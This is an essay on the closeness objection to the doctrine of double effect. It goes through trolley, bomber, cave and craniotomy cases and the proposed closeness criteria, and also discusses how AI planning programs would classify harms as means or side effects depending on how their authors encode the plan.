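# The closeness problem: rules against harming as a means, in ethics and in AI planning

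## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The closeness problem is an objection to moral rules that forbid causing harm as a means to a good end but sometimes allow the same harm as a side effect. The best known of these rules is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology and which philosophers now discuss largely through hypothetical cases about runaway trolleys. Critics argue that whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect depends on how one describes the action, and that with a little ingenuity one can redescribe almost any harmful means as a side effect. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers have written programs that check a machine's plan against such rules. These programs work only from the descriptions their authors have supplied.

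### The switch and the footbridge

The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In the switch case, from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning on the railing. The man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and nothing else at hand is. A small push would send him onto the track, killing him and saving the five.

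Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she had asked about the footbridge case told her that one may not push the man.

In both cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if he does not. If he leaves the switch or the heavy man alone, he kills nobody but lets five people die, so the distinction between killing and letting die does not separate the two cases. Thomson used this point against Foot, who had argued that the driver may steer because he would otherwise run down the five himself.

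People in larger samples agree much less than Thomson's acquaintances did. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers to illustrated cases from 70,000 people through a website. Averaged over the countries, 81 per cent of participants approved of turning the trolley and 51 per cent approved of pushing the man. It is therefore unsafe to assume that most people refuse to push, though the sample was self-selected and about a third of it consisted of young men with a college education. Participants in all 42 countries accepted the switch more readily than the push. This ranking has more than one possible cause, since pushing a man takes personal force and throwing a switch does not. Awad and colleagues list this alongside the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

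The difference is whether the plan depends on the harm. In the switch case, the five would be just as safe if the one workman found a foothold and clung to the side of the tunnel. His death is a side effect, which the agent foresees but the plan does not need. In the footbridge case, the rescue depends on the heavy man, and if he somehow missed the track, the five would die. What happens to him is a means, an effect the plan relies on to reach its goal.

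### Mangan's four conditions

Writers on double effect usually credit the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may use force against an attacker, even fatally, so long as he intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. The standard modern wording comes from the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). On his formulation a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

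1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Foot uses "intend" in a strict sense that covers whatever a person aims at, either as an end or as a means to that end. A person can regret a means and still intend it, as people who lock up the dangerous may regret doing so. She borrows Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for consequences that a person foresees but does not aim at.

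If intending covers means as well as ends, the second condition already contains the third. Mangan's historical argument gives a reason for listing them separately. In 1937 another Jesuit, Vicente Alonso, had claimed that Aquinas forbade the defender to will the attacker's death as an ultimate end but allowed him to will it as a means of staying alive. Mangan replied that Aquinas used "intend" of means too, but conceded that if Alonso were right, Aquinas would not have held the doctrine at all. Almost anyone accepts a ban on wanting harm for its own sake. Double effect is distinctive because it extends the ban to harm that the agent regrets but uses as a means.

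Applying the list to the two trolley cases gives the same result, since only the condition on means separates the switch from the footbridge on its own. Neither bystander wants anybody dead for its own sake, and both have the same reason to act, since five lives are at stake against one. The first condition may rule out the shove, because Thomson holds that shoving a man infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm. But it does not rule out wobbling the handrail on which the heavy man is leaning so that he falls, because wobbling a handrail is indifferent in itself. Thomson imagines this case too, and thinks the wobbling no more permissible than the shove. To explain why, she counts as the bystander's means both the wobbling and every further thing he must succeed in doing by it if the trolley is to threaten one person instead of five, including toppling the man. She used this wider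 notion of means in a theory of rights, not to defend double effect.

The later wording in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires the good effect to flow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one in the order of causality, though not necessarily in time. Suppose the trolley on the side track hits the one workman several seconds before it would have reached the five. The harm comes first in time, but it does not cause the rescue, because turning the trolley has already put the five out of danger.

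Versions of the doctrine differ on whether breaking the condition is always wrong. Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban as absolute, so nobody may ever kill an innocent person as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a secular version without the absolute ban, in which a justification good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing it as a means. On this version, saving five lives might justify turning the trolley but not pushing the heavy man, while saving five thousand might justify both. The secular version also fits ordinary medicine more easily, since a surgeon may amputate a leg to save the patient even though this causes damage as a means. It fits the survey answers better too, because someone who would push the heavy man to save five does not hold that killing as a means is always wrong,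 though he may still think it harder to justify than throwing the switch.

Both versions require deciding whether a death is a means or a side effect. If it is a means, the absolutist version forbids the act that causes it, while the other version requires a stronger justification for the act.

### The two bombers

For a more realistic case, philosophers usually compare two wartime pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both pilots kill the same number of civilians and are equally certain that they will. The common judgement is that terror bombing is wrong, but tactical bombing is permissible if the target is important enough.

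Catholic manuals condemn the terror bomber directly under the condition on means. The Evangelization Station's *Principle of Double Effect*, a pamphlet that reprints the 1967 *New Catholic Encyclopedia* entry, considers an attack on noncombatants meant to lower morale until the enemy sues for peace. It classes the attack as the use of a bad means to obtain a good end.

The bomber cases hold the odds of death fixed, so a reader who still sees a difference between the pilots cannot attribute it to the odds. Foot shows why this matters by comparing her tram driver with a judge who can calm a murderous mob, which holds five hostages, only by having an innocent man executed. If the man on the narrow track survives, the driver does not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. If the innocent man proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him. The comparison shows who needs the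 death, but Foot warns against taking it as a defence of the doctrine. A death that someone is determined to bring about is more likely than one he merely risks, and anybody who counts expected deaths would care about that. The doctrine's defenders need the distinction to matter even when both deaths are equally certain.

### Why foresight alone does not excuse

Under the doctrine, an unintended harm can still be wrong. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and compares them with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to drum up business. The gravediggers need people to die. The merchants did not plan any deaths, but they were still murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing customers.

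Here the fourth condition does its work. A doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine for pain, foreseeing that it may shorten his life, relies on more than the fact that she does not intend the death. If that fact were enough, she could treat kidney stones with a lethal dose. (The example is traditional, but specialists in palliative care regard it as a myth that properly adjusted opioids hasten death.)

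The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that, in addition to meeting the demand of proportion, people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk themselves, or give up part of the benefit, to keep the harm down. For the tactical bomber, that might mean flying lower to aim better, or attacking at an hour when the streets are empty. The customary rules of war that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes similarly require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that double effect, even with a proportion requirement, is not a sufficient test of when bombing is permissible. The usual telling of the tactical bomber's story leaves out any duty to warn.

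So a plan that satisfies the condition on means may still fail another condition. Some absolutists deny that the doctrine permits turning the trolley, even though the workman's death is a side effect. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, doubt that an agent's intentions affect whether an act is permissible. They think intentions matter only for judging how the agent reasoned.

### What a planning program works with

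Making a machine respect the condition on means requires some way of finding the means in its plan. The natural place to look is automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to work out a course of action in advance. Whoever sets up such a program first chooses state variables, each of which can take one of several values. A fact is a variable with a particular value. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the machine can carry it out, and effects, the facts that hold afterwards. Any variable not included in the effects keeps its value. The goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds.

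Take a household robot that has to get a coin out of a china piggy bank while a baby sleeps in the room. Three variables will do. The bank is whole or broken, the coin is inside, loose or in hand, and the baby is asleep or awake. At the start the bank is whole, the coin inside and the baby asleep, and the goal is that the coin is in hand. The robot has two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
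|---|---|---|
| Smash | bank whole, coin inside | bank broken, coin loose, baby awake |
| Take | coin loose | coin in hand |

The plan is to smash and then take, and its structure shows which effects are necessary. Taking the coin requires the coin to be loose, so the loose coin is a means. The plan would work just as well if the noise left the baby asleep, so her waking is a side effect. This is the same division as in the trolley cases, and here we can see it in the table without asking what goes on in anybody's mind.

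The broken bank is harder to classify. No later action has it as a precondition, and if we removed it from the effects of smashing, the coin would still come loose and the robot would still pick it up. By the definitions above, the damage is a side effect. But a different programmer might have left out the value "loose". In her version, smashing breaks the bank and wakes the baby, and the robot can take the coin whenever the bank is broken and the coin is inside. If we remove the broken bank from the effects of smashing in this version, the plan fails at its second step, so the damage is a means. Neither version contains a false statement, and both yield the same two-step plan and predict that the robot will have the coin, the bank will be broken and the baby will be crying.

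This choice of variables, facts and actions is the encoding. Mangan did not think the principle of double effect was anything like a mathematical formula, and he remarked that moralists who apply it to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions. A program given the same encoding each time will reach the same conclusion. But the disagreement may only have moved to the encoding, where the programmer describing the footbridge case has to decide whether the heavy man's blocking the trolley and his dying are one fact or two. What determines the description under which we test an effect?

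## How a harmful means becomes a side effect by redescription

The closeness objection starts from a seemingly fair rule for describing effects, which is to include only the features the plan needs. Anyone can apply this rule to a harmful plan in four steps.

1. Name the harm that the agent is going to cause.
2. Ask which features of that event the plan needs in order to reach its goal.
3. Count those features as the means.
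4. Count everything else about the event as a side effect, including whatever makes it a harm.

In the piggy bank case, the second step selects the loose coin, not the broken china. The steps rest on the view that an agent intends only those features of an effect that the plan needs. Jeff McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, and others call it a strict definition of intended effects. The term used here is "strict reading."

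### The cave and the delivery room

Foot imagines a party of cave explorers who have let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, with the others trapped behind him and floodwater rising. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is inside the cave and he will drown with them. In the other, his head is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him if the explorers leave him alone.

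Suppose the explorers accept a ban on killing as a means but still want to light the fuse. To escape, they need the man's body out of the opening, but they do not need him dead. If he somehow survived being blown apart, the others would still escape, so his death is a side effect. Foot imagines the explorers saying that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She then gives a shorter version, in which they wanted only to blast him out of the cave. The shorter version describes the plan more accurately, because their escape does not require blowing him into small pieces either.

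Foot thought this use of the doctrine ridiculous and expected its defenders to agree. She told the story because of an argument about craniotomy, a real operation. When a child is stuck in the birth canal and the mother will otherwise die, a surgeon can crush the child's skull so that it passes through. Catholic moralists traditionally forbade this as the intended killing of an innocent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that, on their own terms, they should have called the death a side effect, because the mother is saved by the narrowing of the child's head, not by the child's death.

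Foot conceded that Hart's interpretation was reasonable, given how defenders of the doctrine talk, but held that it would make nonsense of the doctrine. She argued that people can want an event under one description and not under another, but that this does not turn it into two events, one of which they aim at. Even if crushing the child's skull and killing the child were two events, she added, they would be much too close together for double effect to separate them. She then asked what the criterion of "closeness" could be, predicted that defenders would have considerable difficulty answering, and moved on to cases where the problem does not arise.

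Hart meant his point as a criticism, but Lawrence Masek accepts it as a conclusion in *The Relevance Thesis and the Trap of Mistakenly Strict Principles about Abortion*. He argues that the woman is in danger because the child is stuck, not because it is alive or unharmed, so a physician can perform the craniotomy without intending death or harm. To check whether an agent intends an effect, he asks whether she would still reach her goal if the effect did not occur and nothing else changed. The physician would still reach hers if the child survived unharmed. Masek contrasts her with a woman who takes a drug knowing that it will end her pregnancy by causing the death of the embryo or fetus, not by expelling it. If the embryo or fetus survived, she would still be pregnant, so her plan depends on its death and she intends it.

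### Civilians who only have to look dead

In 1981 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the same reasoning also clears the terror bomber. As *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises the argument, the civilians only have to seem dead until the war ends, so the bomber's plan would not suffer if a miracle then brought them back to life. In McMahan's version, which needs no miracle, the civilians hide in deep shelters and their government does not find out until it has surrendered, so the bomber still gets everything he was after.

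Neil Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, thinks this fails. The bomber may need only a convincing scene of slaughter, but something has to produce it. He chose to kill people rather than use holograms or mind-altering drugs, so killing is his means to the appearance, and the appearance is his means to the surrender. Delaney is right that a ban on killing as a means covers every link in the chain, not only the last. But the second step applies to the earlier link as well. A bombed street looks like a massacre because the bodies in it are torn and do not move. It would look the same before the surrender even if the people recovered afterward, so producing the scene does not require that they die.

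Delaney takes a case by the philosopher Mark Johnston more seriously, because his reply does not work against it. The rulers of an evil enemy sit in an impregnable fortress with only a set of video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. They will surrender if they see detonations, so their opponents bomb some suitably small towns. The townspeople die, but their deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, because the screens register the blasts and would have shown the same picture if the towns had been secretly evacuated. Killing is not even a means to an appearance here, since the rulers never see a body. The attack still looks like terror bombing, but it has the structure of a tactical bomber's raid, in which the explosion achieves the aim and the deaths are a side effect. David Lewis independently devised much the same case. Delaney (2015) explains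 in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* that neither man published it and that Johnston's version comes from his comments on Delaney's dissertation.

### The man who was only moved

In the footbridge case, the five would be just as safe if the heavy man stopped the trolley and survived unhurt. So the bystander who pushes him can claim that he only wanted to move the man from the bridge to the track, and that the death was a side effect, like the death of the workman in the switch case.

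"Only moved" is a slight overstatement, because the plan also requires the trolley to hit the man and be stopped by his body. Anyone who applies the strict reading carefully must therefore accept that the bystander intends the collision, but not that the bystander intends an injury, because a man made of iron would have stopped the trolley just as well. Unlike the bystander at the switch, the bystander on the bridge still needs somebody on the track, and Warren Quinn later based a version of the doctrine on this difference. But Mangan's condition on means concerns only the bad effect, and merely being on the track is not the bad effect.

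### Why the steps are hard to reject

The second and third steps rest on the common view that what people intend explains what they do. A feature that played no part in an agent's reasoning does not explain what the agent did. Masek says this seems to him like an axiom, and he denies that knowing about a feature is enough to make it intended. His parents gave him the middle name Joseph, which his father and grandfather also had. It was also the first name of a Soviet dictator, and his parents may well have known that, but they did not intend to give him a dictator's name, because that fact was irrelevant to their choice.

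McMahan accepts for the sake of argument that killing the civilians and making them appear dead may be a single effect under two descriptions, but replies that an agent can intend an effect under one description and not under another. This largely answers Foot's remark that there is only one event. His example is a bomber who intends to bomb the civilians but not to bomb his cousins, who are among them. The example is weak because the bomber doesn't know his cousins are there, whereas the explorers know that the blast will kill. Masek's middle-name example is better, because the parents can know both descriptions and still act on only one.

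Defenders of double effect would most like to reject the fourth step, but they rely on it when they call the workman's death in the switch case a side effect. If they use Masek's check to excuse the bystander at the switch, they cannot easily object when the explorers use it.

Aquinas's permission to kill in self-defence depends on an even finer distinction, between intending to incapacitate an attacker and intending to kill him. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that she may fire intending only to incapacitate him, though she knows the flames will kill him. McMahan finds this quite plausible.

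### If only the plan's needs count

McMahan says the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if the strict reading is correct. An end very rarely strictly requires that a person be killed or harmed, so agents could narrow their intentions until the doctrine condemned almost nothing. Even Foot's gravediggers could avoid condemnation, because they need only orders for graves, and poisoned customers in deep comas would bring in the same orders if the local doctors were careless enough to declare them dead. Joshua Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) describes the same threat before trying to answer it. Intentions are so fine-grained, on this account, that an agent almost never has to intend harm.

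"Limitlessly" slightly overstates the problem, because the steps fail in Masek's drug case and when someone wants a death for its own sake. But the philosopher Alison McIntyre, whom Delaney quotes, warns that if agents could deny intending a harm merely because its harmfulness was not what made it useful, double effect would prohibit only the plans of "sadists, torturers and psychopaths". It would no longer apply to the people it was meant for, who regret a harm but use it anyway.

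Masek can accept a narrow notion of intention because he does not think every wrongful killing is intended. He discusses a case by Alexander Pruss, which also appears in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. A truthful magnate promises to make a famine relief donation that will save a hundred lives if a man named Sam sneaks into his zoo at night and kills the first mammal he sees. The first mammal Sam sees is the zookeeper. He shoots her and pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal.

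For Masek, whether Sam intended to kill a human being depends on details that the story leaves out. If Sam recognised a human being and reasoned that killing her would count as killing a mammal, he intended to kill a human being. If he had already decided to shoot a shape too large to be a bird or reptile, and only recognised her as he aimed, he did not intend to. He is guilty of murder either way. Masek suspects that people who find the strict reading absurd are responding to an agent's guilt and mistaking that response for an insight into what he intends.

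He may be right about Sam, but the answer weakens the case for double effect. The terror bomber and the tactical bomber do equal harm, so if the military gain is also equal, the condition on proportion cannot distinguish them. If neither pilot intends the deaths, the conditions on intention and means cannot either. We would then need some other rule to condemn the terror bomber, and the contrast between the two pilots was one of the main reasons for believing in double effect.

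### If nearby harms count too

The obvious response is to count whatever lies very close to the means as intended. Fischer and colleagues describe closeness as a medium through which intention transfers. On this view, the explorers intend the blast, the death is close to the blast, and so they intend the death. Their paper opens with a saying from the Talmud that you cannot cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Most people would agree, but it is difficult to stop the transfer before it reaches harms that defenders of the doctrine want to permit.

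In McMahan's flame-thrower case, a defender incapacitates his attacker by fire. If killing the civilians is so close to making them look dead that the bomber must intend it, then killing the attacker is presumably close enough to incapacitating him that the defender must intend his death. Anyone who condemns the bomber for this reason may have to say that Aquinas's defender also intends to kill.

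An older dispute concerns two operations on pregnant women. Catholic teaching allows a surgeon to remove a cancerous uterus, although the fetus is practically certain to die, because removing the uterus treats the cancer and the death is a side effect. It forbids an abortion performed to save the woman's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see why the death would not be a regretted side effect in both operations (following Boyle 1991), or why the surgeon would not regretfully intend it in both (following Davis 1984). Anyone who permits one operation and forbids the other has to show that the death is closer to the means in the abortion than in the hysterectomy. The certainty of the death does not distinguish the two operations, since the fetus dies in either case.

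Delaney's own proposal had the same problem. To condemn the fortress bombing, he suggested in 2006 that the bomber has a single complex intention, to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians. Critics asked when one should attribute such an intention to a pilot. Wilfrid Sellars, from whom Delaney borrowed the notion, held that an agent has such an intention when he acts despite foreseeing an effect that is a strong reason against acting. But foreseen civilian deaths are always a strong reason against dropping bombs, so by this test the tactical bomber intends them too. Delaney admitted in 2015 that this threatened to erase the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. The test also implies that the bystander at the switch intends the workman's death, since that death is a strong reason against turning the trolley and he turns it anyway.

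*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the ways philosophers have stated the objection. It argues that the strongest form may be a dilemma built from two of these versions, and that nobody has solved it.

### What a solution has to do

A repair has to forbid what the four steps excuse: the dynamite in the cave, the terror raid, the attack staged for the fortress screens and the push from the bridge. A rule about events that happen close together will not cover every case, because the zookeeper's being human and her being a mammal are not two such events. Defenders also disagree about which cases a repair should forbid. Masek would permit the craniotomy. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about fishermen who cast their nets over dolphins to catch the tuna swimming below, often killing the dolphins.

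The same repair must still allow the bystander to turn the trolley. If the explorers intend the fat man's death because it follows at once and for certain from the blast, we may have to say that the bystander intends the workman's death, which follows almost as quickly and just as surely once the trolley hits him. Those who want to permit tactical bombing or the hysterectomy also need a repair that doesn't rule them out for this reason.

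A rule must do more than sort the cases correctly, because a list of the answers would do that too. Delaney uses the term "backsolving" for deciding which plans are wrong and then dividing their effects into intended and foreseen to get that result. He considers a patch for the fortress case, under which an agent who does something to make people appear dead, foreseeing that it will actually kill them, counts as intending their deaths for the purposes of double effect. The patch condemns the fortress bombing, but Delaney rejects it because it abandons the ordinary notion of a means, which has to contribute something to the end, and changes the concept of intention only to make the doctrine look better. McIntyre states the general requirement that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects must not reflect judgments of permissibility, directly or indirectly. Otherwise the doctrine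 could not explain why the push is wrong, since we would have used its wrongness to decide that the death was a means.

A rule can still mention harm without being circular, because calling death a serious harm does not yet judge any act. But the rule cannot rely on the seriousness of death alone. If death, unlike a dictator's name, were too serious for an agent to leave out of what he intends, the rule would condemn pulling the switch as well as pushing the heavy man, because the workman's death is just as serious.

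Backsolving is just as easy with a planning program. A programmer who is already sure that the push is wrong may for that reason enter the heavy man's blocking the trolley and his dying as a single fact. The program will then classify his death as a means and reject the plan, but both results will follow from the verdict she started with.

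## Attempts to say which effects are too close to disown

Most defenders of double effect have kept the word "intended" and tried to add a criterion of closeness. Such a criterion is a closure rule, which starts with what an agent admits to intending and adds whatever else he counts as intending. The rule should add the victim's death in the cave and footbridge cases, but not the workman's death in the switch case.

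In 2015, Dana Kay Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the available proposals and argued that none of them is adequate. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki* (Polish for "dangerous liaisons"), reports many of their objections, adds others, and asks why the debate has stalled.

### Logical, natural and near-certain connections

An obvious idea is that an effect is too close to disown when the means could not have occurred without it. Jonathan Bennett, who argued in 1981 that the terror bomber needs his victims only to appear dead, examined several versions of this idea in 1995.

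Suppose "could not" means logical impossibility. Someone who intends to crush a skull then also intends to change its shape, which seems right. But it is logically possible for God to restore a crushed skull, as Bennett noted, and presumably to reassemble the fat man too. So on this reading, neither the explorers nor the bystander on the bridge intends anyone's death. The test also counts as intended some things that nobody does on purpose. Alexander Pruss remarks in *Plans and their Accomplishment* that every report of his actions entails that 2+2=4, though he has never accomplished that.

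If "could not" instead means causal inevitability, the explorers intend the fat man's death, and so does the bystander who pushes the heavy man, provided that nobody could survive the trolley. But then the bystander at the switch also intends the workman's death if the workman cannot get off the side track, and the surgeon who performs the hysterectomy intends the death of the fetus. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that certainty is irrelevant to intention, since being sure that the workman will die only strengthens the claim that the bystander foresaw his death.

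Criteria based on the agent's certainty have the same defect. According to Chyrowicz, Elizabeth Anscombe wanted to add a principle that people intend to kill if they are certain, or think it highly probable, that their act will kill. David Černý argued in 2020 that a surgeon who knows anatomy cannot rationally crush a child's skull without intending its death, whatever she says about her wishes. He does not say this of the hysterectomy, which he regards as only the removal of a uterus. Chyrowicz answers that the surgeon knows the child will not survive this operation either, and that no additional cause comes between the removal and the death.

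Another proposal is that the explorers intend to kill the fat man because blowing him up and killing him are one act. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that someone who moves his hand, throws a switch and thereby kills a man performs a single act with several descriptions. On this view, blowing up the fat man is the same act as killing him. But turning the trolley is also the same act as killing the workman, so if this reasoning condemns the explorers, it also condemns the bystander at the switch.

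Bennett ended with a test he called "rather loose". Two effects belong together if an ordinary person cannot conceive of anyone bringing about one without the other. An ordinary person can imagine more accurate bombs, or a technology that brings a fetus to term outside the womb, but cannot imagine crushing a baby's head without killing the baby, or turning "smithereens" back into people. The test gives the right answer in the cave case but does less well in the footbridge case, because people have survived being hit by trains, and anyone can imagine the heavy man surviving.

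In another difficult case from Chyrowicz, a bomber targets a weapons store in the basement of a building where civilians live. We can imagine the residents surviving the raid, yet their deaths seem very close to what the bomber intends. She adds that one ordinary person may understand what another finds inconceivable. The result of Bennett's test could also change over time. The surgeon who performs the hysterectomy passes it because people can imagine an artificial womb, and presumably they once could not.

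### Causing a death and constituting it

FitzPatrick looks for a connection that is stronger than causal necessity but weaker than identity. He answers the terror bomber much as Delaney does, saying that killing people is the bomber's chosen means of making them look dead. But he sees that the bomber can still use the explorers' excuse, and he thinks that answering it requires a proper criterion of closeness.

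FitzPatrick's criterion is that a harm is too close to an intended means when the means constitutes the harm and does not merely cause it. In the cave, the dynamite destroys the fat man's body, and that destruction constitutes his death rather than causing it. FitzPatrick compares this to a spot on a target, which nobody can aim at without aiming at the target. In the switch case, the trolley's change of track only causes the workman's death. Even if turning the trolley is the same act as killing the workman, the change of track and the death are still two states of affairs.

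The footbridge case is less clear. The plan needs a collision. If the trolley kills the heavy man at once, his death may well consist in what the collision does to him. But he might instead die in hospital the next day. FitzPatrick discusses a woman who cuts an attacker to get away, foreseeing that he may later bleed to death. He says that she intends the cut but not the death, because a cut on Monday and a death on Tuesday are distinct events. By that reasoning, the bystander on the bridge does not intend a death that comes a day later. This is awkward, since how long the man takes to die should not decide whether the push was an intended killing. FitzPatrick could answer that the bystander at least intends a grave injury, and that this is enough to condemn the push.

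He admits that some cases between the cave and the knife will be unclear, but says that dusk does not stop us from telling day from night. That is a fair answer if most disputed cases lie near the two ends, but the footbridge case seems to lie somewhere in the middle.

FitzPatrick's account does better with bombers. Suppose a pilot destroys a whole district to kill one militant. The other residents play no part in his plan, but FitzPatrick holds that the pilot intends their destruction, because obliterating an area constitutes destroying the people in it, much as erasing a computer file erases its text. In a version of David Lewis's case, a bomber plans to flatten an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from a distance, will believe the inhabitants are dead. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. Their deaths are no use to him,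 but FitzPatrick holds that they are too close to the destruction of the city for him to disown.

FitzPatrick does not want the same reasoning to imply that a surgeon who performs a hysterectomy intends the fetus's death. He says that the removal of the uterus and the death of the fetus are distinct events, even if they happen at about the same time, because they happen to different things. But a district and its residents are also different things, so this would make the district's destruction and the residents' deaths distinct events too. The relevant difference must be that bombing the district destroys whatever is in it, while removing the uterus only starts a process that soon kills the fetus. On that view, a surgeon who destroyed the uterus in place would intend the death, but one who removed it whole would not.

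Chyrowicz argues that although hysterectomy as such does not constitute a death, this one does, because the fetus cannot live outside the womb. The relation between "a uterus has been removed" and the death is causal, but the relation between "a uterus containing a fetus too young to survive has been removed" and the death looks constitutive. The answer therefore depends on the description, and FitzPatrick's criterion does not determine which one to start from.

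Another test comes from Anscombe, cited by Chyrowicz. The trapped explorers could escape by blowing up the fat man or by shifting a boulder that is certain to crush his skull. Shifting the boulder only causes his death, so FitzPatrick must say that the explorers intend the death if they use dynamite but not if they move the boulder. He accepts this kind of result in a milder example, where someone pulls out a plank he needs and the person standing on it falls and gets hurt. He adds that pulling out the plank probably violates the person's rights anyway. His answer will not satisfy anyone who thinks the two ways out of the cave are equally wrong, and for the same reason.

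FitzPatrick raises one counterexample himself. A university cancels financial aid for any student with an F, so having an F constitutes being ineligible for aid. A teacher who knows the policy and thinks it unfair gives a student the F he deserves. She doesn't seem to intend that he lose his aid. FitzPatrick considers insisting that she does, but prefers to limit his criterion to natural relations, excluding conventional ones. The teacher can attribute the loss of aid to the university because it created the link between the grade and the aid, but she couldn't do this if the link were natural, like the one between dynamite and death.

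Nelkin and Rickless object that FitzPatrick gives examples of constitution but no definition that would let us classify new cases. He had already declined to give one because he considered the subject too messy for necessary and sufficient conditions. People may be able to classify cases without a definition, as they do with many concepts, but a planning program cannot, so someone has to enter each constitutive relation by hand.

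In the piggy bank example, the robot gets the coin loose by breaking the bank, so on FitzPatrick's reasoning about the terror bomber the breakage is a means. The first version of the table of actions doesn't show this, because it lists the broken bank and the loose coin as effects of smashing without linking them. A programmer could add the link, but she would first have to decide whether the breakage causes the coin to come loose, constitutes its coming loose, or is another result of the same blow.

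### What the agent's plan contains

Some philosophers look for the missing connection in the agent's reasoning. Michael Bratman holds that an intention sets problems for the agent to solve, rules out plans that conflict with it, and guides what he does as circumstances change. Chyrowicz illustrates this with two pilots. The terror bomber, whose target is a school, has to work out when the children will be there. He will block a useful operation elsewhere if it would cause the school to be evacuated, and he changes course if he hears in the air that the children have moved. The tactical bomber, who is attacking a munitions factory next to the school, does none of this.

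Bratman's test separates the two pilots well, but it implies that the explorers don't intend the fat man's death. They choose the size and position of the charge to clear the opening, and if he survived, they would call for help. Similarly, the bystander on the bridge would adjust his push so that the heavy man lands on the rails, but would do nothing to make sure he dies. The test helps identify what somebody intends on the strict reading, but it adds nothing to that reading.

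Alison Hills accepts that explorers could, in principle, intend the blast without intending the death. She calls a plan "thin" if it contains only an end and the necessary means, and argues that most people's plans contain more. A man who survived the dynamite would probably be in a condition worse than death, so explorers who cared about him would want the explosion to kill him. A bomber who wants civilians to look dead has no better way to do it than killing them. Hills concludes that these agents very probably intend to kill, and that those who deny it are probably insincere.

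Hills's argument is about what people are likely to think, so an unusual explorer could still escape it. Nelkin and Rickless point out a strange consequence for the craniotomy. The less callous the surgeon is, the more reason she has to want the child dead. The argument also helps little with the footbridge case, because the heavy man might recover from his injuries, and a considerate bystander would hope that he does.

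T. A. Cavanaugh says the surgeon in the craniotomy intends to crush the child's skull and that this intention guides her choice of instruments. He argues that intending so grave an injury to an innocent is enough to rule out the operation, whether or not she also intends to kill. Critics, including Nelkin and Rickless, complain that he describes the intention to crush in great detail without explaining why it must include an intention to kill. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) defends Cavanaugh's position against Nelkin and Rickless. Cavanaugh does seem to have an answer, since he does not need an intention to kill if an intended injury is enough. A stricter opponent would object that the surgeon needs only a narrower head, and that the injury is a separate fact.

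Delaney thinks the ordinary concept of intention is enough to stop this regress. He offers a version of his account in which the fortress bomber has a single complex intention, but he prefers one in which the bomber has two intentions and no rational agent could have the first without the second. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, so they cannot be a means. Delaney therefore says that the bomber intends them as an end, though an unwelcome one. This sounds odd, but he thinks that people often say they intend to do things they do not want to do, whereas a completely useless means makes little sense.

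Delaney joins the two intentions by the "felt closeness" of their objects, a notion he takes from Foot and does not try to define. He applies it to the cave, where dismembering a man and killing him are too tightly linked to separate, and to a soldier who can hit a terrorist only by shooting through a hostage. The soldier regards the hostage's death as useless and regrettable, but Delaney says the soldier intends it, and that this is why decent soldiers hesitate. On the footbridge, anyone who feels that being thrown in front of a trolley and being killed belong together can say that the bystander intends the death.

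People may disagree about whether an effect feels too close to disown. Nelkin and Rickless consider Delaney's proposal as imprecise as Bennett's test, and Delaney admits that "closeness" is vague, which is why his title offers it only two cheers. He replies that ethics often has to work with vague concepts, and that without some such principle double effect would permit obvious wrongs. The source of the feeling may be a bigger problem than the vagueness. People may feel that the death is close to the push because they already think the push is wrong. Delaney insists that his notion of intention carries no moral judgment, but when the only evidence is a feeling, it is difficult to check whether someone has worked backward from a moral verdict.

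### When the means is itself bad news

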